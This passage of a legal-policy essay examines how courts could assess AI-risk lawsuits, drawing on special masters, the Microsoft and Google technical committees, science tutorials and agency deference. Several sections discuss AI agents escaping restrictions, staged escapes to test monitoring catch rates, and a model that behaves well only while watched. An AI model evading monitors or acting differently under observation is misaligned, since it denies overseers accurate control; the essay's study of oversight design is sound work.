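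Treating the assessors as witnesses would make more sense. Both sides could ask them what they had seen, and an appointed expert with no ties to any developer could compare their account with the company's records. The judge would have to order the company to give that expert access similar to the assessors', under a protective order, and forbid the company to redact what the expert or the judge sees. But companies might be less open with assessors who could later testify against them.

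### A workable order

An order for an AI case should probably not ask for the probability of a catastrophe, because a neutral expert's guess might carry more weight than it deserved. Like the judge in the earthquake case, the court would do better to ask for things that someone can measure. The San Francisco judge might begin with OpenAI, because of the Hugging Face breach, and appoint a security specialist and a statistician to answer three questions:

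1. Over the past year, how often did the company's AI agents get past a restriction, out of how many runs, and how long did the company take to notice?
2. If the experts stage similar escapes without warning the staff who watch for them, what share does the company's monitoring catch?
3. Which of the safeguards that the parties have proposed would have stopped the recorded escapes, and what would each cost in money and delay?

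For each answer, the experts would also say whether qualified colleagues could reasonably disagree, as Pointer's panel did.

Suppose they stage 200 escapes and the monitoring catches 190. That is 95%, and the true rate is probably between about 91% and 97%. If agents get past their restrictions 1,000 times a year, the monitoring would miss about 30 to 90 escapes, provided that the staged ones resemble the real ones. The judge still wouldn't know whether any of the missed escapes could lead to disaster, but could decide whether to require better monitoring before the next release. The answer to the third question would show what that would cost.

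The order could also avoid several mistakes from the implant cases. Jones's advisers complained that they didn't understand their assignment, and some of Pointer's panelists were surprised to learn that lawyers would question them under oath. The judge should therefore put every instruction in writing, along with notice that the experts will be deposed. The judge could also limit each side to three hours with each expert, as Pointer did before the videos. Each side would nominate candidates, who would complete a conflict-of-interest form and keep it up to date until the case ended. The judge would set a budget and could make the company pay most of it at first, because a nonprofit might not be able to afford half.

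Sixty days would be a tight but plausible deadline for two people with three questions and direct access to the records. If OpenAI replaced its monitoring system during that time, the experts could repeat the staged escapes on the new system.

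## Special masters, technical committees and courts with scientist members

When a court-appointed expert gives evidence, the judge still has to decide what it proves. Judges can also delegate part of their own work. A federal judge can appoint a special master to find facts, manage part of a case or supervise an order. A court's judgment can set up a technical committee of specialists to advise on compliance or check it. Both answer to a generalist judge. Some legislatures have gone further and created specialist tribunals, including a few on which scientists help decide cases.

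### What a judge may hand over

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge give a master any duty that the parties consent to. Without their consent, a master may hold trial proceedings and recommend findings only on issues that no jury will decide, and only if an "exceptional condition", an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages justifies the appointment. The rule is looser before and after trial, when a master can take on matters that the district's judges can't handle effectively and in time.

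If a party objects to a master's findings of fact or conclusions of law, the judge decides those points afresh, though the parties can agree to a lighter review of the facts if the judge approves. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters* notes that in the American system, a master's procedural rulings stand unless the master abused their discretion. Until 2003, a judge sitting without a jury had to accept a master's findings unless they were clearly wrong. An account from the Colorado Judicial Branch describes a draft rule that would have kept that standard for less important facts, but the final rule made fresh review the norm. So a judge who appoints a master because the science is too hard may still have to decide the hardest points.

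The leading case on the limits of using special masters is *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). Walter La Buy, a federal judge in Chicago, had sent two antitrust cases to a master for trial because they were complicated and his calendar was full. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". Masters exist to help judges with particular tasks, not to replace them, and neither a crowded calendar nor a complex case is enough to justify handing over the whole trial. The justices thought complexity made an experienced judge more necessary. A federal judge therefore couldn't send a trial about AI to a computer scientist just because it was hard to follow.

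The two AI suits are in state courts, which have their own versions of this rule. California's equivalent of a master is a referee. If the parties agree, a referee can decide the whole case, and the decision counts as the court's. Otherwise, the judge can refer only certain matters, such as a long set of accounts or a question of fact that comes up on a motion, and the findings are advisory. The San Francisco judge could probably ask a referee how often a company's monitoring had failed, but not whether the companies had broken the law. Florida's rules require the parties' consent to a magistrate, so OpenAI could refuse one.

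### Microsoft's master and Microsoft's committee

In 1997 the Justice Department complained that Microsoft was violating an earlier settlement by making computer manufacturers take its browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who studied the internet, as special master, and told him to propose findings of fact and law within about six months. Microsoft objected that Lessig was biased, citing an email he had written to a rival browser company in which he joked about selling his soul by installing Explorer.

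The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ended Lessig's appointment in June 1998. It held that Jackson had in effect imposed a "surrogate judge" on the parties, and that complexity didn't justify doing so.

By then the government had brought a much broader antitrust case, which it largely won. Another judge approved a settlement in 2002, and this time a technical committee of three experts helped to enforce it. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The committee had offices near Microsoft's, read source code, interviewed employees and tested new versions of Windows and Internet Explorer before their release. By 2006 the committee and its staff had grown to 40 people.

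The committee's hardest job involved an order that Microsoft explain to competitors how their servers could communicate with Windows. Microsoft had never properly documented this, and some of the engineers who understood it had left. Documenting it should have taken nine months but took years, and Microsoft's staff for the task grew from 10 people to 800. The committee gave Microsoft seven days to correct high-priority errors in the documents and 17 days to correct medium-priority ones, and Microsoft then closed hundreds of outstanding problems. The committee sometimes wrote the documentation itself.

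Arnao and colleagues consider the committee a success. One contributor to their report works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that would benefit from a strong committee in the Google case, but the details come largely from court filings. They are good evidence that outside engineers can find out whether a software company is obeying an order. Economists and lawyers still dispute whether the order did much for competition.

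Lessig would have made a recommendation on whether Microsoft had broken its obligations in the first place. The committee began work after a court had approved those obligations, and it reported on whether Microsoft was meeting them. A judge can delegate this kind of supervision much more easily than a finding of liability, because the parties have already had the chance to argue their case or, as here, have settled.

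The distinction is less clear in practice. The Microsoft judgment contained general requirements, and the committee turned them into specific ones. A vaguer order leaves more for the supervisor to decide. The D.C. Circuit also set a limit on supervision in *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), a suit over money the government held for Native Americans. The trial judge had appointed a monitor to investigate the Interior Department, and the appeals court ruled that the judge couldn't give anyone a wide-ranging, inquisitorial role over the department's objection.

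### Google and the crystal ball

The most recent large example is the government's antitrust case over Google's search engine. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He then had to choose a remedy while AI chatbots were changing how people look for information. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025 that the parties were asking him to gaze into a "crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

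He dealt with this partly by ordering less than the government wanted. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. He also set up a technical committee. In his second opinion (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 5 December 2025), he explained that he rejected remedies that lacked enough evidence, but deferred to the government where doubts remained because it had already proved a violation. Plaintiffs who want a temporary order against an AI company have not yet proved a violation, so they can't expect the same deference.

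The committee has five members, with expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, or who was an expert witness in the case, needs the judge's approval to serve. Members can't work for these companies for a year after serving. Google pays all the committee's costs. The committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and study its source code, and it must tell the plaintiffs immediately if it suspects a violation.

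Google can ask Judge Mehta to review any recommendation about what the judgment requires. Mehta wrote that he was "wary of being called in as a referee to the minutiae". Both sides promised to bring him only the most important disputes, but he said he was skeptical.

The committee's first year supports his skepticism. He appointed Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd on 21 January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The two sides then argued about pay. PYMNTS reports that the government wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses.

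The three couldn't start work until 30 March, nearly four months after the judgment, because they first had to negotiate agreements on services, confidentiality and protection from lawsuits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), Google sent its first draft of the source-code agreement only in mid-April. By early May, Google still hadn't named someone for the security interview the committee had requested a month earlier. The plaintiffs expected competitors to begin receiving data in late fall 2026 at the earliest. Mehta had allowed for some of this delay, expecting setup to take about one of the judgment's six years.

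The last two members, the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto, joined later (Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*). In June Mehta said he wanted to avoid a "battle royale" over the committee, but predicted that future disputes could be resolved "very quickly" (May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*). In August the parties were still discussing who would cover the legal risks of the committee's staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Google has also complained that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the remedies order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed and asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ.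 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

It's too early to say whether the committee will help competition. But it hasn't shown that a court can set up technical supervision quickly, even with a cooperative judge and a defendant that can easily afford it. Judges still choose supervision. In September 2026, the court in a separate case about Google's advertising technology left that business intact and ordered a monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*).

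### Tribunals with specialist members

Congress created a specialized tribunal in 1986 for people who believe a vaccine injured them. Eight special masters at the U.S. Court of Federal Claims hear these cases. They are lawyers, not doctors, and they become expert by hearing the same kind of case for years.

Their biggest test came when more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Three special masters each heard a test case on the theory that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. All three rejected that theory in 2009, and in 2010 they rejected a second theory, about thimerosal alone. Their decisions agreed with the large epidemiological studies. This is decent evidence that experienced lawyers can recognize a scientific consensus, but there is no such consensus on the danger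 of frontier AI.

The program has been much less successful at deciding quickly. The law gives a special master 240 days, not counting suspensions, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken about five and a half years on average. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015) that the program had largely failed to provide the fast, non-adversarial compensation that Congress intended.

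On India's National Green Tribunal, which Parliament created in 2010, experts sit with judges on environmental cases and vote on the decisions. The law requires them to apply the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Many of the experts are scientists or engineers, but long-serving officials with five years of environmental work also qualify. Gitanjali Nain Gill, who interviewed members for *Environmental Justice in India: The National Green Tribunal and Expert Members* (2016), found that the experts were central to the tribunal's decisions. Interviews with members can't establish whether the experts' judgments were correct.

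India's National Green Tribunal has experts on the bench but has still relied heavily on outside committees. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the tribunal may ask a committee for facts but can't leave the decision to one, which is close to what the US Supreme Court said in *La Buy*.

The Land and Environment Court in New South Wales, Australia, has had specialist members as well as judges since 1980. These members, called commissioners, come from fields such as planning, engineering and ecology. They decide most appeals about building permits on their own, and a judge reviews their decisions only on points of law. When a commissioner sits with a judge, the commissioner advises but doesn't vote. The court aims to finish 95% of building permit appeals within six months.

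In *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), the court heard a dispute over a mobile phone tower that residents of a Sydney suburb opposed because they feared its radiation. The chief judge, Brian Preston, held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. The threat needs some scientific support, not just public fear. If both conditions are met, the developer has to show that the threat is negligible. Preston approved the tower because its emissions were far below the national safety limit.

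An American appeals panel refused to shift the burden of proof this way in the Reserve Mining case. Even if a court did shift it, a plaintiff in an AI case would still need to show a credible threat. Preston could also compare the tower with an official exposure limit, but nobody has set one for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

Nobody seems to have tested whether tribunals with scientist members judge danger more accurately than generalist judges do, and a comparison would be hard because the two kinds of court hear different cases. The judges in Florida and San Francisco also could not set up such a tribunal themselves, because only a legislature can create one.

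### The science court that nobody built

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a more radical design. He thought public arguments about technology mixed scientific facts with political values, and that scientists should settle the facts separately. In 1976 a task force of presidential advisers worked out a version that became known as the science court.

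Scientists would act as advocates for each side. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other would accept or challenge each one. The advocates would then cross-examine each other about the disputed claims before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields who had no stake in the answer. The panel would publish its findings but not recommend a policy. In an AI case, it might rule on whether a company's monitoring catches most escapes, and leave others to decide whether that was good enough.

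Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, because whoever chooses the questions has already decided what matters. They also worried that a panel's verdict might make unsettled science look settled, and that politicians would treat a finding of fact as a decision about policy.

Minnesota came closest to trying the idea. In the late 1970s, when farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line, Governor Rudy Perpich suggested that a science court examine its health effects. But the farmers also cared about whether the state needed the line and why it had to cross their land. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never met. No government has run a full science court since, so there is no evidence on how well one would perform.

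The critics were right that a panel can't answer the whole question. But this objection is weaker when a judge is available to choose the questions for the panel after hearing both sides and to decide what follows from the answers.

### A supervised order on AI training

Florida wants OpenAI to develop new models only with independent guardrails. A judge could enforce such an order only if it specified exactly what OpenAI had to do, because a company can't be in contempt of an instruction it couldn't understand. Florida's rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it restrains, so an order for "adequate safeguards" would be too vague.

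The judge should decide what the company has to demonstrate and how well, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable. Specialists should design a test for this and keep its details from the company, so that nobody can train a model or a monitoring team to pass it.

Suppose a court order allows a new training run only if a company's monitoring catches at least 190 of 200 staged escapes. A system that really catches 95% of escapes would pass only about 58% of the time, because it will often miss an eleventh escape by chance. A system that catches 92% would pass about 7% of the time, but if the company could take the test ten times, that system would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once. The order would therefore have to limit retakes or count the results of every attempt.

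The Google committee is a reasonable model for choosing supervisors and giving them access. It has members from both sides, rules on conflicts of interest, and access to systems and staff. An AI committee would also need to test unreleased models. It should run those tests on the company's premises, since a stolen copy of a powerful model could cause the kind of harm the order is meant to prevent. The judge could avoid some of the delays in the Google case by attaching standard agreements on pay, confidentiality and access to the order, so that members could start work while the lawyers argued over changes.

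A committee like Mehta's would suit the Florida case better than the San Francisco case. Mehta described his committee as an "enforcement arm of the government", and the plaintiff in Florida is a government. In San Francisco, such a committee would give four private groups a way to inspect five competing companies. It would be easier to defend there if it reported to the judge and had no members chosen by the plaintiffs alone.

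Employees and outside researchers might want to tell the committee about problems in confidence. Google asked to see everything from third parties that its committee considered. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May limited disclosure to the information the committee had relied on, because Mehta thought people might otherwise hold back. He also noted that Google had cited no authority entitling a defendant to pretrial-style disclosure after judgment. An AI company subject to a temporary order would not have had its trial yet, so it could reasonably demand to see more.

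**Resolving disputes.** Judge Mehta took four weeks to settle that question, although both sides had asked him to hurry. An AI order would need a timetable with deadlines for the judge as well as the parties. This example is invented and assumes the committee is already at work.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company gives notice of a training run and describes its safeguards |
| 21 | The committee finishes its tests and reports to both sides and the judge |
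| 24 | Either side files objections |
| 30 | The judge rules |

The order would have to specify whether the run could start if the judge missed the deadline. Letting it start would reward the company for filing long and complicated objections, and making it wait would reward the plaintiffs for doing so. The fairest default is probably to follow the committee's report until the judge rules, so a run the committee had approved could begin and one it had rejected would wait. The Google judgment has a similar rule for some disputes, which lets Google go ahead if the judge hasn't acted within two weeks after the plaintiffs go to court.

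Testing before a run starts can show whether the company can contain and monitor a model, but not what the finished model will be able to do, so the committee would need to test again during training and before release. The company might divide one large run into several smaller ones to avoid giving notice, so the order should define a run by the total computing power used to train a model.

The judge would still decide whether the company had broken the law, whether to punish it for disobeying, and when to change or end the order. The judge would also decide whether the test measured the right thing. A company might catch 99% of staged escapes and still build a model that behaves well only while it has to. No committee could rule that out with current methods, and its members might disagree about how likely it was. The judge would then have to choose between experts again, but on whether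 this run should wait for a better test, which is a narrower question than whether to halt development altogether.

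## Tutorials and science training for judges

A judge who appoints an expert or a committee still has to understand what they report. Courts can teach the judge the science in a tutorial for one case, or through handbooks and courses that any judge can use. Both are cheaper and quicker than a panel of experts, but someone has to choose the teacher, who may want one side to win.

### How a tutorial works

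In a tutorial, the parties' lawyers or scientists explain the technology to the judge, often with slides. The federal rules don't set out a procedure, so each judge decides who speaks and for how long. Speakers usually don't take an oath, and the other side usually can't cross-examine them, though the judge can interrupt with questions. A court reporter may record the session and the parties may file their slides, but neither makes the speakers' statements evidence. A party that wants to prove a disputed fact must still call a witness or submit a sworn statement.

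If the judge in San Francisco held a tutorial, an engineer could explain how companies confine AI agents to a test environment and what a log of an agent's actions looks like. If the engineer added that OpenAI had set up its own test environment carelessly, the judge would have to ignore the remark until a witness testified to it. That may be hard, since the judges in the anchoring experiments couldn't ignore numbers they weren't supposed to use.

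Judges who manage thousands of similar injury claims over a drug or chemical often hold a "science day" early on. Each side explains the product and the disease, and the judge often promises that nobody may use the presentations against the speakers later. This lets scientists talk more freely. But if nobody keeps a transcript, an appeals court can't see what influenced the judge.

A science day doesn't replace a hearing on the evidence. In the litigation over whether the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer, Judge Vince Chhabria spent a week in March 2018 hearing experts testify under oath and answer cross-examination. He needed that testimony to decide which experts a jury could hear, and he still found the question very close.

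### A climate lesson in San Francisco

The best-known tutorial took place the same month in the same courthouse. San Francisco and Oakland had sued five oil companies for public nuisance, the doctrine Florida is now using against OpenAI. The cities wanted the companies to pay for sea walls and other protection against rising seas. The case, *City of Oakland v. BP*, went to Judge William Alsup, who had appointed an economist in *Oracle v. Google*.

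Alsup asked for a tutorial in two parts. NRDC's *Climate Change on Trial in Federal Court* says the first was to cover the history of climate research, and the second "the best science now available" on warming, melting glaciers, rising seas and coastal flooding. He also sent both sides eight questions, which appear in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Judge in California Suit against Oil Companies Orders Climate Tutorial*. He asked what had caused the ice ages, why carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation when oxygen and nitrogen don't, whether human breathing adds to the carbon dioxide in the air, and what the main sources of the extra carbon dioxide and the extra heat were.

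These were good questions for a tutorial because they were about how the climate works, and scientists could check the answers. None required an estimate of the probability of a disaster.

The session lasted about five hours. The Inquirer's *Judge gets lesson on climate change* (2018) reports that Alsup warned the audience not to expect "fireworks" and said he wanted to avoid politics. The cities brought scientists, including Donald Wuebbles, a lead author of the US government's climate assessment. Chevron sent its lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, who said the company accepted the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

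Boutrous still chose his material to help his client. Science Friday's *Climate Science Goes to Court in California Oil Case* describes how he portrayed climate research as a history of uncertainty, trial and error. KQED reported from the courtroom that he limited some of his sea-level evidence to certain years, and that Wuebbles responded by pointing out how far the science had advanced since 2012.

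The other four companies said nothing. Alsup told them they couldn't stay silent and later claim that Boutrous hadn't spoken for them, and he gave them two weeks to list any disagreements. He also criticized the cities for describing an internal industry document as evidence that the companies secretly knew about the danger, pointing out that it mostly summarized a public IPCC report.

In June 2018 Alsup dismissed the case. Geiling (2020) stresses that he did not reject the science. He wrote that his order "accepts the science behind global warming" and that both sides did too. But to decide whether selling oil was a nuisance, he would have had to weigh the worldwide harms and benefits of fossil fuels, and he thought that was a job for Congress and the president. Most of the emissions also came from other countries, so a ruling could interfere with foreign policy. For emissions inside the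 United States, he relied on *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision that had left the matter to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Ninth Circuit vacated his ruling in 2020, holding that the nuisance claim did not arise under federal law, and the suit later returned to California's state courts.

The tutorial did little to decide the outcome. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Alsup would have had to accept most of the cities' science anyway. But the session did get the companies to publicly commit to facts they might otherwise have disputed for years.

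An AI company could make the same argument as the oil companies. It could agree that frontier AI might be catastrophic, as several chief executives have said, but argue that a danger this large is for Congress to deal with. Teaching a judge how models work would not help the judge assess that argument.

### Lawyers explain language models

Alsup held another tutorial in January 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A group of authors had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Daily Journal's *Authors v Anthropic* (2025) reports that attorneys for both sides presented and that Alsup questioned them throughout.

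*Technology Tutorial* (Nelson, 2025), a set of 69 slides on file with the court, explains training in four steps. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It adjusts those numbers to reflect the surrounding words, then predicts the next token. Training repeats this millions of times and corrects the model after each wrong prediction. In one example, the model is given "one giant leap for" and at first assigns a higher probability to "penguins" (52%) than to "mankind" (46%).

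This is a reasonable introduction, but Nelson was also arguing the authors' case. On the first slide after the title, Nelson repeated their allegation that Anthropic had used books without permission, and on another described AI as really "Human Imitation". The last of the three parts was about why books are so valuable to language models, which the authors wanted the judge to remember when he considered what Anthropic owed them. In the summary of its own presentation, Anthropic instead emphasized that models learn facts, patterns and relationships to create new material. That is close to the legal test for fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

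By May, Alsup was leaning toward a split decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). In June he ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. His ruling shows that he understood the process, because he went through the stages at which Anthropic copied a book, including cleaning the text and converting it to tokens, and treated training separately from the library. But he may have learned this from the briefs and experts' sworn statements rather than from the tutorial.

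Alsup also avoided the hardest technical question, whether a trained model contains copies of the books. The plaintiffs said it held compressed copies, and he assumed they were right because the answer didn't change his conclusion. Two days later, Chhabria ruled on a similar suit against Meta. He disagreed with Alsup about law and economics, but not about how a language model works. He criticized Alsup for paying too little attention to the harm that AI-written books could do to the market for human ones.

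In the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, both sides gave Judge Sidney Stein a tutorial on the technology on 26 June 2025. *Dueling AI Demos From OpenAI, News Groups* (Soni, 2025) reports that they explained key details differently. *OpenAI, Copyright Plaintiffs Demo AI Technology for NY Judge* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenAI insisted its models don't store data but learn statistical relationships. That can mislead a listener even if it is technically right, since a model with no stored files can sometimes reproduce long passages from its training data. At trial, the other side could make an expert admit this under cross-examination, but in a tutorial the judge has to know what to ask.

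The judges in Florida and San Francisco could reduce this problem by sending both sides the same written questions, as Alsup did in the climate case. They might ask how an agent gets out of a test environment, how the company would notice, and how much a model's written reasoning reveals about what it is doing. Each side could then mark the answers it disputes, and the experts who testify later could focus on those.

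But the climate tutorial went smoothly largely because both sides accepted the IPCC's work. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in full in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reports that researchers disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. A tutorial could therefore give a judge an agreed account of how AI agents work, but not an agreed estimate of the danger.

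### The handbook and its missing chapter

Judges can also read about the science on their own. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* on 31 December 2025, with new chapters on AI and climate science. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that she used the manual to supplement, "and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me" (*Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, 2026). Using the manual this way gives its authors a good deal of influence, even though nobody cross-examines them.

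Baker and Hobart (2025) write in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* that judges "need to know good questions to ask", and they don't try to make judges into AI experts. They expected the field to change before the manual reached print. A judge should find out, for instance, how someone is using a model, whether its designers intended that use, and whether the factfinder understands the model's "strengths, limitations, and risks, such as bias". They single out bias and algorithms that predict human behavior as likely to produce lawsuits, and also cover faked evidence.

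These priorities make sense for most courts, where a judge is much more likely to see a doubtful facial recognition match than a request to stop AI development. They are less useful in the two AI suits. Baker and Hobart's introduction and outline don't mention loss of control, and their emphasis on the people who write the code and select the data could leave a judge unprepared for AI agents that do things nobody intended.

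The chapter also contains a small mistake about the history of AI. Baker and Hobart write that AlphaGo, the Google system that beat a champion Go player in 2016, learned without training data. The 2016 version first studied millions of positions from human games, and only a later one learned entirely by playing itself. The mistake wouldn't affect a case, but a judge would have no reason to suspect it.

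The climate chapter was far more controversial. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw it. The center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence on 6 February that the center had omitted it (Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026)).

The National Academies at first kept the chapter on their own website. In July President Trump ordered officials to look into the Academies' federal funding, and on 7 August the Academies took the chapter down while they reviewed how they had produced it. They said the review was not about "the validity of climate science" (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*).

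The critics mainly object to who wrote the chapter. Its authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, both have ties to Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and the attorneys general complained that the two had consulted nobody who disagreed with them. In *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, Pielke (2026) found that more than 40% of the chapter's text on linking extreme weather to climate change matched a 2020 article whose lead author, Michael Burger, also works with a law firm that represents cities suing oil companies. Pielke calls this ghost authorship, which seems too strong because Wentz and Horton co-authored the article and so were partly reusing their own work.

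Defenders reply that the chapter went through the same checks as the rest of the manual. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that a committee of judges and scientists reviewed the draft and that a separate group then examined it anonymously. Wentz and Horton (2026) published their own defense. Gertner thought it absurd to demand equal space for people who reject well-established science. One source the attorneys general wanted in the chapter was a Department of Energy report that played down the dangers of climate change. Scientists had heavily criticized that report, and a federal judge ruled in January that the department had broken the law in issuing it.

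Even Chevron accepted the basic science in Alsup's courtroom, but the cities and the oil companies disagree about how far scientists can trace particular damage to particular emissions. A guide for judges on that question shouldn't share so much text with an article by one side's lawyer. The conflict-of-interest form used for the breast implant panel would probably have revealed the connection, which was a reason to have someone else review or rewrite the section. Instead, the center removed all 90 pages within about a week without identifying an error, and that gave other officials reason to think that pressure works.

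A chapter on the dangers of frontier AI would face the same kind of attack. Most people qualified to write it work for AI developers or for groups that warn about AI, and either side could complain to Congress about authors from the other.

### Two weeks of economics

The best evidence on whether teaching changes judges' decisions comes from a course on economics. From 1976 to 1998, law professor Henry Manne's Economics Institute for Federal Judges offered judges an intensive, all-expenses-paid two-week program at a beachside hotel. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who thanked the organizers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

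Judges who choose to study economics may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, instead measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court who had already attended or would attend later. The course was often full and took judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so it is unlikely that trained judges simply got different cases.

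| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Votes against federal labor and environmental agencies | Up about 16 percentage points |
| Chance that a convicted defendant goes to prison | Up about 6 percentage points |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% |
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Statistical language in appeals court opinions | No increase, possibly a decrease |

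With an effect of 16 points, a judge who used to vote against these agencies in 40 of 100 cases would now do so in 56. Just as important for AI cases, judges came away using economic concepts, such as costs and incentives, but apparently no more inclined to use statistical language. A course on AI risk might likewise make judges more worried or more relaxed about AI without making them better at checking a forecast.

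The figures are less certain than they look. In some versions of the analysis, judges had begun to vote against the agencies more often before they took the course, so Ash and colleagues can't rule out that some enrolled because their views were changing. The effect on those votes also disappears when the researchers stop giving each judge's year equal weight. The method mostly captures effects in the first few years after the course.

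A change in rulings isn't necessarily a bias, either. Ash and colleagues cite an earlier study in which litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this training, which may mean that those decisions were better. Someone who thinks the agencies were overreaching could also consider the votes against them better decisions.

The choice of teachers and topics probably mattered. The program invited economists from the left and the right, but George Priest, who taught on it regularly, recalled that the liberals got subjects far from their usual work. Paul Samuelson often lectured on personal investing, and Orley Ashenfelter on predicting the price of wine. Milton Friedman liked to begin with the case for legalizing drugs. After judges took the course, the share of defendants they sent to prison rose by about 8 percentage points for non-drug crimes, but by only about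 4 points for drug crimes, an increase that could have been due to chance. This pattern is consistent with Friedman having influenced the judges, but it doesn't prove that he did.

AI companies and the donors who fund research on AI catastrophes could both easily afford to run a course like Manne's. Either group could hire distinguished scientists, teach nothing false, and still influence judges by choosing which subjects got the most time. A tutorial carries less of this risk because the other side is in the room and can tell the judge what the first speaker left out.

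## Leaving the judgment to expert agencies

A judge who doubts that a court can assess the dangers of AI may be able to leave the question to an agency. Under American law, the judge can dismiss the case, pause it, or accept an agency's answer as long as it is reasonable. Nearly all of these options depend on a legislature having already given the question to an agency.

### Power plants and the EPA

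In *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a request much like the ones in the AI suits. Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power companies whose plants emitted 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about a tenth of the US total. They called the emissions a public nuisance under federal common law, which federal judges develop through their own decisions. They wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and then lower the caps for at least a decade.

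The justices ruled unanimously against the plaintiffs. The Clean Air Act authorized the EPA to regulate these emissions, and the justices held that this displaced any federal common law on the subject, even though the EPA hadn't yet set limits. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges couldn't use nuisance law to overrule the agency even if it decided against limits. The plaintiffs could only ask a court to check that the agency had followed the statute and had not acted arbitrarily.

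Ginsburg thought the EPA was "surely better equipped to do the job" than individual judges issuing one injunction at a time. The agency can commission studies, invite comments from anyone and consult state regulators, while a judge has only the evidence the parties present. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other judges, so two courts could set different limits for similar plants.

Justice Ginsburg overstated the limits on judges when she wrote in American Electric Power v. Connecticut that they may not "convene groups of experts for advice". Judge Jones had done almost exactly that in the Oregon breast implant cases. Her better argument was that setting any emissions cap requires weighing the environmental benefit against energy needs and economic disruption, and that Congress had chosen the EPA to do this.

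The EPA's later record is less encouraging. In 2015 it issued a rule limiting carbon dioxide from existing power plants, but the Supreme Court suspended the rule the next year. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Court held that the EPA had exceeded its powers under the section of the Clean Air Act that Ginsburg had relied on. The companies still faced no federal cap on their carbon dioxide eleven years after judges left the matter to the agency.

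This doctrine gives AI companies little help because displacement applies to federal common law, and both AI suits rely on state law. Congress can override state law too, but courts want clearer evidence that it meant to. Ginsburg left the plaintiffs' state nuisance claims undecided. Congress also hasn't given any agency the power to decide who may train a frontier model.

### Pausing a case or declining it

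Under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, a court pauses a case so an agency can first decide an issue within its expertise. In a 1956 case, the Army had shipped napalm bombs by rail without their fuses. The railroads charged the high rate for incendiary bombs, but the government said the cargo was only thickened gasoline in steel cases. The Supreme Court sent the question to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the rates and understood why bombs cost more to carry.

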